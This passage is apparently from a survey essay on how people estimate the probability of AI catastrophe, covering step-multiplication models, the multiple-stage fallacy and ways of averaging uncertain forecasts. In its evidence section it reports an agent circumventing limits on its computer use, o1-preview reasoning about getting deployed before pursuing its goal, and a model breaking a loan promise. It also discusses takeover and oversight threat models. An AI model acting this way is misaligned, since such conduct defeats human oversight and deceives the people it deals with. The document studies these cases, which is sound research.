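The counting argument also depends on most goals being dangerous. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and power help with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal would seek them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. He represents a desire as a function that gives each possible world a number, higher if the AI likes that world better, and draws each number independently. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected value. An action is "convergent", in a weak sense, if the AI picks it from n options with a probability above 1/n.

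Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or open up more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

The first bias can be small. Suppose an AI chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and its values for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so its value is less often extreme and therefore less often the highest. The AI picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%.

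The bias towards more choices can be much larger. If one door leads to a single outcome and another to a free choice among nine, the best of the ten outcomes is behind the second door 90% of the time. But if someone counts those nine as one outcome, "the AI keeps running", and draws a single value for it, the figure falls to 50%. With independent random desires, the probability therefore depends again on how the possibilities are divided. A real agent would probably also value similar worlds similarly, which independent draws do not allow for.

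Gallow says the natural objection is to his probability distribution over desires, and he asks critics which distribution they would use instead. He sees no natural way to parameterise the decisions an AI might face, so some of his results depend on further assumptions about those decisions. He concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

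In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the line between good and bad goals. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but it needn't aim to disempower anyone. If every such flaw counts as misalignment, nearly all AIs will be misaligned, but we can infer little from that about catastrophe. The claim that most AIs will be misaligned needs a much stronger argument if the term covers only those that would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve their goals. Thorstad notes that most people don't rob banks, even though they find money useful for almost everything they want.

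Thorstad adds that no known example of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the second kind. In one case, an agent learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model understands the moral objection, but a scheming model would give the same answer.

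### Evidence from trained models

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* places several observations on the ten-level scale. An AI system built to carry out research tried to get around limits on its computer use, because its objective mentioned only finishing the research. It did not try to hide this, and more careful feedback would probably have prevented it, so the case belongs at levels 1 to 3. In tests in 2024, evaluators at Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a given goal above all else. The model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed and work towards its goal afterwards. That resembles level 4 or higher, but the evaluators had supplied both the goal and the pressure to pursue it.

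*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) separates three claims that people combine when they say an AI schemes: it has goals people didn't intend, it tends to pursue them on its own, and it knowingly conceals this. The o1-preview test provides evidence of an ability to conceal but little evidence about which goals training produces, so it is relevant to the scale of levels but not to the count of goals.

*Exploring the Mechanisms Behind Opus 4.6’s Refusal to Pay Back Its Loan* (2026) describes a newer, similar case, in which an Anthropic model was tasked with accumulating as much play money as possible on a betting site. It borrowed 5,000 units and promised to repay them, but didn't. Another copy of the model, working from summaries of the logs, wrote that the refusal was deliberate, though its account is weak evidence of the original's reasons. People had again set the goal. The case suggests that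 training had not made the model keep a promise when doing so conflicted with its task, which is a failure at the low levels.

Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), whose author builds alignment tests full time, argues that leading models are less aware of this than many people believe. If that is right, good results are stronger evidence that the lower levels are enough for today's models. They are still much weaker evidence against the pessimistic scenario because, as Anthropic warns, the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

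CoinRun bears more directly on the count of goals, since nobody gave the agent a goal in words and the researchers could see which one it learned. But it is a very simple system, and similar evidence from models that understand their own training would be far more informative. None of these observations helps much in estimating effort. A technique that works on a current model shows which level that model needed, but not how many more researcher-years it would take to develop one that works on a far more capable model.

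## Splitting the path to catastrophe into steps

In each of the examples for capability, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, a single quantity determines whether catastrophe happens, but a real catastrophe would probably depend on all three. So forecasters often divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability for each, and multiply the probabilities. Their answer depends on how many steps they list and on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival.

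In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires every step to happen. If there are k steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is (1/2)^k. In a disjunctive model, any one of several events is enough for catastrophe, so survival requires avoiding all of them. If there are k events, and each has a 50% chance of being avoided once the earlier ones have been avoided, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1/2)^k.

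| Number of steps | Catastrophe needs all of them | Survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Someone who has no idea how any of four steps will turn out can therefore arrive at a 6.25% or a 93.75% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether they list steps needed for catastrophe or steps needed for survival. The right list depends on how the world works, so they can't choose it on the basis of their ignorance. Both kinds of list are plausible for AI. A takeover requires an AI that is capable enough, has dangerous goals and gets past people's attempts to stop it. But survival may require every developer of very capable AI to avoid a fatal mistake, year after year.

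An argument can also mix the two structures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes and gives each pathway its own risk. A pathway with four steps at 50% each has a 6.25% chance of ending in catastrophe. With eleven such pathways, all independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 51%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the best-known conjunctive argument. It concerns AI systems that plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

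| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
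| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. The last premise allows that humanity could lose power without its future losing most of its value. If permanent loss of control counts as the catastrophe, that premise is unnecessary and the result is 5.4%.

He had reasons for each number. For example, he put the fifth premise at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from disempowering everyone. But these reasons were compatible with a wide range of numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

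Carlsmith also worried that people dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the answer. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is 4.6%. Someone who gave every premise 50% would get 12.5% from the short version and 1.6% from the long one, so Carlsmith's answer depends much less on the number of premises than theirs would. This is a weak test, though, because he already knew the answer from the long version and tried to make the two consistent.

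He considered his product a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also pointed out that a single-step forecast can be too high, because the forecaster may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

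### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, alignment could give powerful AI goals that keep it from destroying us, and if alignment fails too, oversight could let people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail:

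P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given the failure so far) × P(no alignment, given both failures) × P(no oversight, given all three failures)

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count AI rule that leaves people free in their personal lives, so their definition is narrower than one that treats any permanent loss of control as an AI catastrophe. The period they consider is a few thousand years.

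| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Two of their calculations need correcting. For someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, they put the probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81% in both the preprint and the published version. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75^4). They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that ratio applies to destruction, which the pessimist puts at 65.6% and the optimist at 0.01%. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a ratio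 of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues hope that starting from survival will put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. But catastrophe in their model still requires every layer to fail, so each added layer can only lower its probability. They conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, "at least 5%", because someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get below that. The moderate optimist's estimate is only 6.25%, though, so a fifth layer with more than a 20% chance of success would take it below 5%.

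Oversight, one of the four layers, also involves many steps to survival because it has to keep working for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks would build up over that time. A person with no idea whether oversight would last 3,000 years might put the chance at 50%. The same person might say 99.9% for a single year, which sounds confident but gives only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years if the yearly risk is constant. The 50% answer requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,300.

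### Grossi's refinements

The philosopher Marco Grossi accepts the product formula but shows that the moderate optimist's 6.25% doesn't survive a closer look at the layers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the best way to oversee a powerful AI is probably with another AI, which has to be aligned. He therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the first kind is useless. Being indifferent between the two kinds, he gives half of the 50% chance of oversight to each, which leaves 25% once alignment has failed. The last layer now fails with a probability of 75%, and

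0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

The rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase, though Grossi calls it "roughly a 33% increase". The 33% may come from dividing the added 3.125 points by the new figure instead of the old one.

He then counts a ban on powerful AI as another kind of oversight, since it is a crude way to keep dangerous systems under control. A ban that has already failed can't help. With three equally likely kinds of oversight, only one of which can still help, the chance of oversight falls to 0.5/3, or 17%, and the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

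The halving is questionable because Cappelen and colleagues' 50% was already the chance of oversight given that alignment had failed, so they could apply all of it to the methods that remain. Grossi's numbers are also inconsistent. He assumes that AI-based oversight works if alignment succeeds and fails otherwise, so it should have the same 50% chance as alignment, but the halving gives it 25%. Lowering alignment to 25% would make the probability of destruction 12.5%. Keeping alignment at 50% and giving each kind of oversight a 50% chance would make oversight certain to work and destruction impossible.

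His next change moves the answer the other way. He adds a catch-all layer for any survival stories the list may have missed and gives it 50% as well. If this layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each gets 50%.

| List of layers | Calculation | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.5^4 | 6.25% |
| Oversight divided into two kinds | 0.5^3 × 0.75 | 9.4% |
| Oversight divided into three kinds | 0.5^3 × 0.83 | 10.4% |
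| The original four and one unknown story | 0.5^5 | 3.1% |
| The original four and four unknown stories | 0.5^8 | 0.39% |

The highest answer is 27 times the lowest, with no new information about AI to explain the difference. Grossi notes that the principle of indifference is controversial, and concludes that we can't give the unknown stories a number or even a range. That undermines his earlier claim that the risk is "significantly higher than 6.25%" even for someone who is indifferent.

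His more durable point is that the layers affect each other. Suppose an accident leads to a ban, research loses its funding, and someone builds a powerful AI anyway. Oversight methods would then be out of date, so the failed ban would have weakened the last layer. The product formula can account for this, but only if the person estimating the last probability considers it.

Shared causes matter even more when there are many layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is a 1% chance that something defeats all ten at once, such as an AI that can fool every test, the risk is about 1%, the same as with the single technique.

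### Survival stories that nobody listed

One scenario that could fit Grossi's catch-all is the "multipolar" world described in Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, where many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. People survive in this world even if AI progress doesn't plateau, the systems aren't aligned, and humans don't oversee them.

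Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this world as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that the label makes little difference, but that it matters whether people had such a world in mind when they estimated the probability of oversight. If they didn't, he argues, their estimate of the probability of destruction is too high. He likewise rejects a catch-all story because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't imagined.

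Dung infers that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, while a list of ways to catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound. He recommends using both, and adds that if someone's lower bound exceeds their upper bound, at least one must be wrong. One person could not consistently hold both the moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's later figure of over 10%, even though the 6.25% covers thousands of years and Carlsmith's figure only the period to 2070. The bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the listed stories, so someone who is too pessimistic about every premise can get a "lower bound" that is far too high.

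In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar survival as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party (illness, a better party, no babysitter), you will rarely be wrong because of a reason you didn't think of. This comparison seems too optimistic. We know why people miss parties because we have been to many, but nobody has seen a world with superhuman AI.

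They also give a simple model in which many AI systems are safer than one. It uses an invented 30% chance that any given system is aligned, so humanity has a 30% chance of surviving a single superintelligent AI. With many such systems, about 30% are aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones secure enough resources for humanity to survive. They warn that the systems might fight, or that the misaligned ones might be stronger. The model also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Similar training might make them all aligned or all misaligned, in which case the chance of survival would fall back to 30%.

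### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to attack the whole method of multiplying stages, and named three errors that people make with it:

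- They don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone through. A Trump who had won four stages was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
- They give middling probabilities to everything, so a long enough list can make any event look improbable.

A simple model shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose all the stages share one unknown chance of success with a uniform prior, as people's survival did in the earlier example of counting survivors. Each stage taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of passing all k is 1/(k+1). For six stages this is 14%, compared with 1.6% if the stages are independent. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is (1/7)/(1/5), or 71%, close to the markets' estimate. If an AI catastrophe requires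 four steps, the same model gives it a 20% chance instead of 6.25%, and if survival requires four steps, the chance of catastrophe is 80% instead of 93.75%. The match with the markets may be luck, and the stages of an election, which all depend on a candidate's popularity, are more alike than the steps to an AI catastrophe. For example, learning that AI has become very capable tells us fairly little about whether its goals are safe.

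Multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities always gives the right answer, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never reasoning in stages. The errors come from the numbers people put in. Commenters on his post objected that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it, and one recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used stages all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which makes the estimate too high. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance ends up with 65%.

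Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the three premises of the short version of Carlsmith's argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought that was a bit low, partly because he hadn't fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith and Soares used the same three premises, so the number of stages can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises, about how hard safe AI is to build and how much damage unsafe AI would do.

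Carlsmith's replies to Soares focus on those beliefs. Soares thinks the benefits of better reasoning can arrive suddenly, since working out 90% of a design for microscopic machines doesn't provide 90% of their effect. Carlsmith answered that the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and later ones gradually improved. This disagreement affects whether Carlsmith's premises are all separate steps. If AI goes almost directly from causing serious damage to taking over, the fifth premise is nearly certain once the fourth is true, and the product of the six probabilities rises from 5% to about 13%. Carlsmith also asked how Soares's numbers would change if human-level AI arrived only after 2070, and Soares said he would then be much more hopeful.

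A newer dispute shows how to check for the problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20% that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

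0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had failed. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the estimates still relied on general uncertainty at each stage. To show where that can lead, Harms gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. These modest-sounding estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

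Together, the two alignment stages imply a 91% chance that somebody solves alignment. If Bentham's Bulldog had treated alignment as a single stage and given it the same 70% chance of success, his final estimate would have been 8.6%. He may believe the 91%, but he could check by estimating that chance directly before splitting it into stages.

### Catastrophe by two routes

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine steps to catastrophe with steps to survival. In their model, AI has to become able to do all economically valuable work better than people (probability p₁), and then take over the important decisions (p₂). After that there are two ways to fail. The AI may be misaligned from the start (p₃), or it may start out aligned but resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment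 is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting every probability to 50%, which Growiec and Prettner call "radically agnostic", gives a result of 19%. That is three times the moderate optimist's 6.25%, although that model also has four probabilities, all set to 50%. The result is higher here because survival after a takeover needs two things to go well. There is a 25% chance that the first two steps both happen, and then a 75% chance that at least one of those two things goes wrong.

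They also choose values that reproduce estimates published by well-known people, which range from below 0.01% to over 95%. Because they picked the inputs to match, the fit is no evidence for the model. They also warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. The exercise does show that very different assumptions can produce similar totals. A scenario in which powerful AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over gives a total of 20%, almost the same as the agnostic scenario. People who hold these two views would report nearly the same probability but disagree about whether to prepare for powerful AI at all.

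### The three examples multiplied

The choices of steps and scale can also jointly affect the probability of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe requires all three conditions from the earlier invented examples, and that they are independent: AI capability passes the danger line, takeoff lasts less than a year, and researchers run out of time to solve alignment. Every row of the table uses the same ranges and danger lines, and the rows differ only in the scale on which the prior is uniform.

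| Capability | Takeoff | Alignment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure rate, 3% | duration, 9% | share solved per researcher-year, 1% | 0.003% |
| failure rate, 3% | speed, 91% | share solved per researcher-year, 1% | 0.03% |
| hours, 97% | duration, 9% | researcher-years, 99% | 9% |
| logarithm, 50% | logarithm, 50% | logarithm, 50% | 12.5% |
| hours, 97% | speed, 91% | researcher-years, 99% | 87% |

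In the examples, the choice of scale changed the probability by a factor of 32 for capability, 10 for takeoff and 100 for alignment. These factors multiply, so the highest answer is 32,000 times the lowest. Using the same kind of scale for every step can still give very different answers. Hours, years and researcher-years, which people would probably use by default, give 9%, while their inverses give 0.03%.

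The three conditions wouldn't be independent. A fast takeoff leaves less time for research, and more capable AI is probably harder to align, so the dangerous cases would tend to occur together. If they always occurred together, the logarithmic scales would give 50% instead of 12.5%. If any one of the three conditions were enough for catastrophe, the same priors would give probabilities between 13% and 99.997%.

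## Averaging over uncertain inputs and rival models

Someone as unsure of the steps as Carlsmith was can give each one a distribution (several possible values, each with a weight) and multiply out every combination. This produces many possible probabilities of catastrophe, so reporting a single number requires choosing which average to use.

Suppose catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two values are independent, the probability of catastrophe has four equally likely values: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25% and their median is 9%. A third average, popular among forecasters, uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the four odds, taking the fourth root and converting back to a probability gives the geometric mean of odds, 12.5%. All three averages summarise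 the same beliefs, but the highest is almost three times the lowest.

### Spread and correlation

For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

mean(xy) = mean(x) · mean(y) + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It is zero for independent steps, so the mean of the product is 50% × 50% = 25%. Someone certain that each step has a probability of exactly 50% would get the same 25%. Being unsure of the steps pulls the median down from 25% to 9% but leaves the mean where it was.

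Correlation between the steps does change the mean.

| Values of the two steps | Possible products | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% |
| Always both high or both low | 1%, 81% | 41% |
| Always one high and one low | 9% | 9% |

The probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe could easily rise and fall together, for instance if most of the steps depend on how hard alignment is. The effect on the mean grows with the number of steps. With six steps of this kind, the mean probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if the steps' probabilities are independent and 27% if they always match.

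### Froolow's 1.6%

The best-known attempt to put distributions on Carlsmith's premises uses a method from research on alien life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked how surprised we should be to see no other civilisations. In their simplest example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^-44. If each factor instead has a uniform prior from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

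They then replaced the invented ranges with published estimates, repeatedly drawing one at random for each factor and multiplying the results. In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow did the same for AI, in an essay on "dissolving" AI risk. Froolow asked 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each question and multiplied the answers. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying one typical answer per question.

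The gap between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average, not from uncertainty. The 18.7% is the result of taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and multiplying those means, while the 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated products. With arithmetic means, the gap almost disappears. Multiplying the mean answers gives 9.74%, and the mean of the simulated products is 9.65%. The formula predicts this agreement when the steps are independent.

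Commenters on the essay objected that anyone who has to bet needs the mean. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure. Another imagined a game that you win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you can't tell which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the game is worth an average of $5 per play, but someone who used the 9% would turn it down.

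The simulation also mixed different people's answers, because it drew the estimate for each step separately. One commenter gave the example of two people, one who gives 10% for each of the six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the simulation picks one of the two people at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. Froolow replied that correlations in the actual survey were mostly modest, and calculated the result with each person's answers kept together.

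| Froolow's survey | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | about 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | about 17% | about 2.3% |

Even modest correlations nearly doubled the mean. The geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, also depends heavily on the lowest answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question. A single answer of 0% would have made the geometric mean zero, so Froolow changed every 0% to 1%.

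Froolow's main defence was that the distribution matters more than any average. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder mentions that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one local electrician and 1% for all others. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the two kinds of house need very different precautions. This is a good argument for research that could distinguish a dangerous future from a safe one. But it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%, and it works only if the simulated worlds correspond to something we could discover. A survey respondent who answers 50% may think the outcome depends on later accidents, or may be torn between 1% and 99%. The survey recorded both as 50%, so the spread in Froolow's results comes from disagreement between people and leaves out each person's own uncertainty.

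### Pooling other people's estimates

Froolow's preference for the geometric mean of odds has better support for combining forecasts from different people. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the mean. It also responds more to a confident expert. If one person says 10% and another moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.33%.

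However, the geometric mean of odds can give inconsistent answers when there are more than two outcomes, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows. Suppose the outcomes are extinction, permanent loss of control, and neither, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. Rescaling the total to 100% raises each outcome to a third, but then the probability of extinction is a third if all three outcomes are considered and 32.5% if extinction is considered alone. The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is a third in both cases.

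According to the same essay, the mean is exactly right when one of several experts or models is correct and you have no idea which. In other cases neither average works, because the combined probability also depends on the experts' prior. If two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence and move to 25%, each has evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Together their evidence favours "no" by nine to one, so the combined probability is 10%, lower than either expert's. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

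A person weighing several views of AI, one of which may be right, should therefore use the arithmetic mean. The choice is less clear for a survey of experts. The Metaculus results favour the geometric mean of odds, but they come from resolved questions, and nobody can check which average works best for AI catastrophe.

### A model that readers can change

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by Chrisman and colleagues, turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities for the premises or select those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. They can also give some reviewers more weight than others, and choose how much to trust the calculation relative to broader considerations, such as the record of past predictions of disaster. The result depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Under a distribution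 fitted to the reviewers' answers, an expert's estimates have a 50% chance of multiplying to less than 1% and a 10% chance of multiplying to more than 15%.

Users can also widen the uncertainty around any set of inputs. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, the median falls to about 0.75% as the uncertainty grows, while the mean barely moves. Chrisman and colleagues call the apparent fall in risk an illusion, and note that it reverses when survival, rather than catastrophe, requires every step. In the two-step example, if survival requires both steps, the median probability of catastrophe is 91% and the mean is 75%. Someone who relied on the median would conclude that greater uncertainty makes AI safer or more dangerous depending on how they phrased the steps.

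The effect is real for alien life because an empty galaxy requires a very low product. Its probability therefore depends on the lower end of the distribution, which uncertainty makes heavier. The probability of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is the mean of the whole distribution.

### One pessimistic model among several

People are often unsure which model to use at all, as well as which numbers to put into it. In titotal's draft post *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a character called Harriet has three models of AI. In one, AI rapidly becomes vastly more intelligent than people and catastrophe is almost certain. In another, progress is gradual, early accidents prompt precautions, and the risk is 1%. In the last, current AI is mostly hype and the risk is one in a trillion. She gives them weights of 5%, 70% and 25%:

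0.05 × 100% + 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 0.0000000001% = 5.7%

Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from the model she considers least likely. Raising the risk in her favourite model from 1% to 2% would increase her answer only to 6.4%, whereas doubling the weight on the pessimistic model would increase it to over 10%.

Harriet's weights are judgements. If she made no such judgements and gave each model a third, she would get 34%. titotal suggests that she could split the middle model into three versions, with low, medium and high security around dangerous weapons. Equal weights on the five models would then give about 21%, assuming the three versions still average 1%. Model averaging therefore has the same problem as a list of outcomes, because the result depends mostly on how many pessimistic models are included.

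### The humble cosmologist

titotal's main puzzle concerns the chance that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. A journalist presses a cosmologist for a probability. He has no idea even of the order of magnitude, so he gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10^-100 and 10^-99, a 1% chance that it is between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. His median is 10^-50. The journalist takes the mean and reports that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

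The cosmologist has put a log-uniform prior on the probability itself, and 90% of the mean comes from the top order of magnitude. The mean is approximately

1 / ln(1/floor)

where the floor is the lowest risk he allows. A floor of 10^-10 gives 1 in 23, and a floor of 10^-1000 gives 1 in 2,303. A commenter noted that the answer goes to zero as the floor does, so the wider the range he admits, the safer he appears to think we are.

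titotal objects to acting on such a number. Suppose a device would certainly prevent a shutdown but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the mean, the cosmologist should switch it on, and titotal would refuse. We have good evidence that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has only about a one in a million chance of hitting us this century. There is no such evidence about simulators, so titotal worries that taking the mean rewards ideas for being hard to disprove.

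Several commenters sided with the journalist, and the arithmetic supports them. The weak point is the 1% probability given to a risk above 10%, which is just one divided by the number of orders of magnitude on the cosmologist's list. If the cosmologist finds 1 in 230 absurd, he has a reason to lower that probability. Switching to the median wouldn't help, because two people with the same beliefs can have different medians. "A 10% risk" and "a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 90% chance that it is impossible" both have a mean of 10%, but their medians are 10% and zero.

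Another commenter thought the journalist's headline was still misleading, and would have reported a 1% chance that the risk is high. That wording gives people a reason to investigate whether the risk is high before they build any devices.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

*Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a December post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, is also about where the weight on an alarming model comes from. Its main target is the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the best model implies low stakes. The dispute concerns the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. If the hypothesis is true, surviving this century could secure a very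 long future.

Thorstad thinks such claims need evidence before anyone assigns them a 1% probability. Anybody can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time. Countless such scenarios are mutually exclusive, so most must have tiny probabilities. He also splits the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is now perhaps 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay that low for perhaps a million years or more. If each had a 10% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000.

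Chappell replied that he had used 1% only as an illustration. He argued that showing a hypothesis to be "probably false" doesn't justify ignoring it, just as the low chance of a house fire doesn't justify going without insurance. He also denied that Thorstad's low priors should stand until somebody refutes them, since reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with.

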